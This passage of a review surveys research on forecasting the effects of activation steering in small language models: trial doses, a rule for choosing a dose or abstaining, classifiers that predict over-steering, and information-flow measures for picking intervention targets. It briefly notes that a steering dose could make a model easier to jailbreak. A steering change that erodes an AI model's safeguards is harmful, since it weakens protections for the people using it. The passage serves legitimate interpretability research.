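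A small dose works as a trial because an intervention's effect is roughly proportional to its dose. If a dose of 0.1 lowers a neighbour margin by 0.04, simple scaling predicts a fall of 0.10 at 0.25 and 0.20 at 0.5, so only the dose of 0.5 should cross the damage threshold of 0.157. In Qwen3-1.7B, the change in the neighbour margin at the trial dose predicted damage almost as well as the full set of measurements, with an AUROC of 0.840 compared with 0.858. The gap was larger for predicting whether the intervention would reach its target, where a single measurement had an AUROC of 0.708 and the full set 0.815.

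The result is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the trial measures the same margins on the same probes as the final test. It shows that researchers can extrapolate from one dose to another, but not that they can use a trial on some questions to forecast the effect on others, which is the harder problem that Tan and colleagues exposed.

The localization measures were also at a disadvantage because each direction came from at most 26 statements. An activation in Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 numbers, so good separation could be due to chance, as in the triage study. Measures from larger samples might forecast better.

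Even the full forecasts make many mistakes. Only about 11% of paths in Qwen3-1.7B reached the target, so a ranking can have a high AUROC and still put many failures near the top. Average precision, which reflects the share of successes among the highest-ranked paths, was 0.36 for reaching the target, compared with about 0.11 for a random ranking.

### Choosing a dose or doing nothing

Jing and colleagues used the forecasts to decide whether to steer and how strongly. They measured the benefit of a dose by its utility:

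utility = target movement in the intended direction − fall in neighbour margin − fall in ability margin

A rise in either of the last two margins earns nothing. The rule forecasts the utility of each available dose and calculates

score = forecast utility + 0.1 × forecast probability that the dose is clean − 0.01 × size of the dose

It picks the dose with the highest score, or abstains if no score is above zero. For example, a dose of 0.5 with a forecast utility of −0.03 and a 20% chance of being clean scores −0.03 + 0.02 − 0.005 = −0.015. If every other dose scores lower, the model stays unsteered.

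The team tested the rule on 100 new records in Qwen3-1.7B. The fixed dose in the table had the highest average utility on the training records.

| Policy | Utility, suppression | Neighbour damage, suppression | Utility, enhancement | Neighbour damage, enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steer | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed dose of 1 | −0.041 | 6.0% | −0.026 | 5.2% |
| Rule without trial doses | −0.018 | 3.7% | −0.017 | 4.2% |
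| Rule with trial doses | 0.013 | 1.8% | 0.008 | 2.2% |
| Best dose in hindsight | 0.084 | not given | 0.089 | not given |

For suppression, the rule abstained on about 45% of paths with or without the trial doses, but neighbour damage was half as common when it used them. The trial doses therefore helped the rule decide when to abstain or which dose to use. With them, the rule needed about 2.6 tested doses per path, compared with 26 for a full search, not counting the work of finding the directions.

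The fixed dose is an easy policy to beat because it did worse than never steering. The rule's gain over never steering was small but statistically significant for suppression (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.025). For enhancement, the interval included zero (−0.001 to 0.019). The rule achieved only about 15% of the best possible utility for suppression and 9% for enhancement. It was mainly useful for avoiding harm, since it didn't reach the target significantly more often than the fixed dose did.

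### From margins to written answers

These gains do not show that the models gave better answers. When Jing and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B write freely, steering often changed the text, but no located direction corrected a wrong answer. In Qwen3.5-2B, where the doses were much stronger relative to the model's activations, three kinds of located direction corrected seven wrong answers and made ten correct ones wrong. The measurements used for the forecasts also transferred only weakly to ROME edits.

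Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, forecast the written answer directly, using a short trial at the full dose. The model writes the first few tokens under steering, and a classifier then predicts how the whole answer will turn out. They tested 150 concepts, from emojis to the manner of a lawyer, on 50 prompts in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A language model labelled 1.4 million answers as under-steered (lacking the concept), over-steered (no longer making sense as a reply) or successful (having the concept and still answering the prompt).

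Averaged over all doses, the success rate was only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method used to find the direction. As the dose rose, successes first became more common and then gave way to over-steering. The doses at which these changes happened differed greatly between concepts.

To make a forecast, Fan and colleagues take the prompt and the first few tokens generated with steering, then run the model on them again without steering. Because the tokens are identical, any difference between the activations in the two runs comes from steering. The classifier uses the size and direction of this difference at several layers and tokens, along with the dose and the length of the steering vector.

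The researchers scored the forecasts by macro-F1. The F1 score for one outcome combines the share of forecasts of that outcome that are right with the share of actual cases that the classifier finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the three outcomes. On concepts that weren't in the training data, the classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.72. With only the dose and the vector's length, both available before steering, it scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The trial clearly improved the forecasts, but much of the classifier's performance came from knowing the dose and the vector's length.

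The classifier recognized 87–93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20–37% of successes for under-steering. It was still useful for choosing a dose. For differences of averages, a search guided by the classifier found a working dose about 98% as often as an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Compared with a simpler search that raises the dose until an answer succeeds, which is a fairer baseline, the guided search needed about 40% as many tokens.

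However, Fan and colleagues didn't test neighbouring knowledge or safeguards, so an answer could count as a success even if the same dose made the model easier to jailbreak.

A trial can also test the layer instead of the steering vector. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a result by Billa, who measured how sensitive layers are to a disturbance. Across 26 layers in five model families, the more sensitive layers tended to be harder to steer (rank correlation −0.71).

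### When observation might be enough

In an earlier study, *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues found that observation can suggest good targets in very small networks. They trained classifiers on biased data and tried to reduce the bias by removing connections. In one dataset, the network predicted whether a person had a high income, and its predictions also reflected the person's sex.

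They first measured how much information each neuron carries about a variable M, such as sex. Some information is visible only in combination with other neurons, so they took the largest value over all sets S of neurons in the same layer:

flow(neuron) = max over S of I(M; neuron's activity | activity of S)

Here I is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing the neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about M when the activity of S is already known. The flow along a connection is I multiplied by the absolute value of the connection's weight.

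A connection with zero weight therefore has zero flow, however much information the neuron carries. But the measure can miss a neuron that acts as a gate. Suppose the next neuron passes M on when W is 0 and outputs nothing when W is below −1. W carries no information about M, but removing W sets it to 0, so the next neuron always passes M on.

In a network with three hidden neurons, removing a first-layer connection affected accuracy more when the connection had more information flow about income (a correlation of magnitude 0.77). In the last layer, the correlation was only 0.11. In a network with five hidden layers of six neurons, trained on images of digits, no correlation exceeded 0.19, and some had the wrong sign. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection has little influence in a larger network. Removing several connections or neurons with a high ratio of bias flow to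 accuracy flow still reduced bias, with a modest loss of accuracy. In the smaller income network, removing these worked better than removing connections or neurons at random.

Some side effects can also be forecast from observation in language models, which are much larger. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed each of 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect.

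The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. This is a reason for caution about forecasts like Upadhyaya and Sikdar's, which rely on the similarity between harm features and language features.

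Ong and colleagues did better by estimating, from ordinary runs, how a change at the steered layer would alter the activations a few layers later. They then used linear probes to estimate the resulting change in each behaviour. This method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68–78% of the major side effects it flagged. But the researchers had already used steering to choose the layer and to confirm that each direction changed its target behaviour, so the forecasts did not rely on observation alone.

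Researchers can also rank autoencoder features from observation, after some calibration on steering results. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four models. He trained a simple predictor on some of them, using statistics such as how closely a feature's decoder vector resembles others, and used it to rank the rest. In GPT-2 Small, the features ranked highest had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In the other three models, only one of these two advantages was statistically reliable.

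The most informative statistic also differed between models, so a predictor calibrated in one model may not work in another. For example, features' tendency to be active together was one of Duan's useful signals, but *Look Before You Steer* found that it didn't reliably predict how features respond to steering, while the similarity of their decoder vectors did.

Observation may therefore be enough to shorten a list of candidates, if earlier interventions in the same model have shown that the observed measure predicts the outcome. An engineer with 16,000 features could rank them by that measure and give trial doses only to the best few hundred. Missing a good feature would matter little, because she could use another. She would still need to measure side effects on safeguards directly, because missing one could do much more harm.
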